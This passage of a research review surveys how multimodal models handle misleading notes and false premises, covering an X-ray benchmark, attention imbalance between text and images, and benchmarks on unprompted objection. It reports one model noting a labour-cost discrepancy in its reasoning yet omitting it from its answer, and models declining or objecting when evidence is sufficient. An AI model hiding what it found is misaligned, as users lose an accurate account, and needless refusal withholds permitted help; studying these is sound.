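| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Reason for the examination | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier X-ray (misleading: another patient's) | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow on the image | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

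Another patient's X-ray overturned 35.7% of correct readings, but the reliable version, the same patient's earlier X-ray, overturned 29.2%. Most of that effect therefore comes from adding any second image. The gap between misleading and reliable notes was far larger, and the misleading notes usually pushed the model to the finding they named.

Many of the overturned readings may have been lucky guesses, which are easily lost when anything in the prompt changes. Accuracy from the X-ray alone ranged from 8.3% to 35.8%, and guessing among 12 options would give 8.3%. But luck can't explain why so many answers moved to the suggested finding.

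In a small follow-up, Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to prefer the image when it conflicted with the context. Misleading notes then overturned 41.1% of the model's correct readings, down from 76.7%. Telling the model that the image was the primary evidence, but not how to handle a conflict, made almost no difference (75.3%).

### Noticing that two sources disagree

To reject a premise for a good reason, a model has to notice what contradicts it. *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (Wu, Kale and Raghunathan, 2025) tested this with 500 questions about photographs. GPT-4o wrote a description that contradicted each photograph on the detail the question was about, and an image generator made a picture from that description. The researchers could then present the contradiction as two texts, two pictures, or one of each, and they counted how often the model's reply mentioned it.

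Models reported about 90% of contradictions within one modality, but as few as 3% of those between a text and a picture. The two figures apparently come from different models or settings, because the largest reported drop was 65%. The multimodal models were GPT-4o, LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian, all from 2024, so the gap matters more here than the exact rates.

Their explanation is that models give text and images unequal attention. Softmax depends only on the differences between attention scores. If every image token scores 2 lower than an equally relevant text token, the shortfall cancels out when the model compares two pictures. But when it compares a picture with a text, each image token gets only e⁻², or about 14%, of the text token's weight, and the model may answer from the text without detecting a contradiction. Training on pictures and texts in separate examples does little to correct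 the shortfall, because it mostly cancels out in those examples too.

Raising the image tokens' scores in LLaVA-NeXT increased reports of conflict by 18 points, which supports the explanation. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on examples that each combined a text task with an unrelated image task and required answers to both. This reduced the imbalance by 34% and doubled the rate at which the model reported conflicts. Training on the same data split into separate examples helped very little. None of the training depended on contradictions, so the model did not simply learn to report them, but it may have learned a broader habit of addressing everything in the prompt.

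### Objecting without being asked

A model may detect a flaw in a question without pointing it out. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 3,146 flawed questions and counted how often they pointed out the flaw without being asked to. Answers that corrected the flaw without mentioning it did not count.

| Type of flaw | Items | Examples | Flaws pointed out, range of averages by subtype |
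|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear expression | 584 | Ambiguous reference, unclear request | 16–23% |
| Contradictory premises | 862 | Text against picture, picture against picture, text against itself | 12–39% |
| Missing premise | 1,405 | Hidden part of a picture, missing or unrelated picture, missing instruction | 19–57% |
| Unanswerable request | 295 | The random seed behind a plotted graph | 71% |

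The overall average was 33.2%. Only the 284 items whose text contradicts the picture closely resemble the conflicts above, and models differed widely on them. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 70% of these contradictions and Qwen3-VL 235B 67%, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11% for GPT-5.1.

*Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, tested how models performed when instructed to check the premises for errors. With this instruction, the average detection rate of ten models rose from 7.9% to 39.2%. GPT-4o's rate rose from 4.7% to 55.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 22.0% to 57.7%.

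Part of such a rise may come from models objecting more often to everything, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a text-only study, a model instructed to challenge premises explicitly objected to 74% of false premises, up from 0%, but it also objected to 57% of sound questions.

Li and colleagues measured false alarms for seven models on 639 pairs of sound and flawed questions. Qwen3-VL 235B objected to 58.8% of the flawed questions and 18.8% of the sound ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected to 39.6% and 1.6%. If one question in 20 were flawed, only about 14% of Qwen's objections would be justified, compared with 57% of Claude's. Qwen's higher detection rate may therefore not benefit someone whose questions are mostly sound.

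Models sometimes notice a flawed premise in their written reasoning but don't mention it in their answer. Across five reasoning models, the models identified 47% of flaws in their reasoning and mentioned 28% in their final answers. In one case, a question gave a company's direct labour cost as $35,000, while the table in the picture gave $25,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted the discrepancy in its reasoning and worked out both totals, $82,000 and $72,000. It then answered $82,000 without mentioning the other figure. Li and colleagues think models drop such findings to comply with the request. The multiple-choice format may also have contributed here, since both totals were among the options and the question called for one.

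*Senses Wide Shut* (2026) examines whether the same gap between detecting a conflict and acting on it explains why models accept false claims about video and sound. Rebalancing attention, one possible remedy, may help a model notice a conflict, but it won't make the model report one it has already detected.

### Follow, weigh or ask

Researchers disagree about what a model should do with a doubtful premise when it has no instructions for handling one. One position is that it should follow the context, because people often know things that a model doesn't, and accepting what they say is normal cooperation. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) makes this point about maths problems with an unsupported price added to the question, such as "Given that Wendi sells each of them for $3". A model that computes $42 from this has given a legitimate conditional answer, since nobody asked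 it to check the price. The drawback is that the user may never learn that the answer rests on an unsupported figure.

Another position is that the model should trust the best-supported source. The X-ray results give a good argument for this, and they also show why a fixed preference for the picture is a poor substitute. GPT-5.5 identified 30.4% of findings from the X-ray alone, 70.8% with a reliable note and 10.8% with a misleading one. If a share r of notes is reliable, its expected accuracy with notes is

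10.8% + r × (70.8% − 10.8%)

This exceeds 30.4% once r is above about 0.33. On these figures, GPT-5.5 would do better with notes than without them even if only four in ten were reliable. The reliable notes came from the radiologist's report on the same X-ray, so notes in practice might help less. Still, a model that reads X-rays poorly has good reason to defer to a note, even though the benchmark counts this as an error whenever the note is wrong. But to follow this policy, a model needs some idea of how reliable each source is, and prompts rarely provide that.

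The third position is that the model should state the conflict and ask the user about it. Asking suits the labour costs example, because the answer depends on which figure is correct and the prompt doesn't establish that. But many false premises don't affect the answer. In *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026), users repeatedly misdescribe something in a picture, for example by calling a pickup truck a sedan and asking which way it faces. On average, the 20 models tested corrected 56% of mistakes about what an object was, 41% about its properties and 15% about its location. The researchers don't count answering without a correction as an error, though their measure can't distinguish tact from a failure to notice the mistake.

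Qwen3.6-Plus replied that the vehicle was a pickup truck and was facing left. Correcting the premise and answering in one reply avoids most of the interruption of asking the user, and seems the best default when the model can tell which source is right. Asking is worth the interruption when the answer depends on the conflict and a mistake would be serious. Asking too readily is also a problem, since the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) found that models given mixtures of text, video and audio also decline to answer when the evidence is sufficient.

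A score for any of these policies is fair only if the model could tell which one applied.

| Policy under test | What the prompt should say | What the test should include |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the context | Assume the premise, or answer only from the passage | Questions about the premise, not about the world |
| Trust the best-supported source | Where each source comes from, its date and how reliable it is | Reliable and misleading versions of each source |
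| State the conflict and ask | Objecting, asking and declining are all allowed | Sound questions, to count false alarms |

Tests of unprompted objection omit the permission in the last row by design, because users rarely ask a model to check their premises. Their scores measure a model's default behaviour and can seriously understate its ability to find errors. The X-ray test restricted models further by accepting only a single letter from A to L, so a model that noticed the conflict between the note and the image could not report it.
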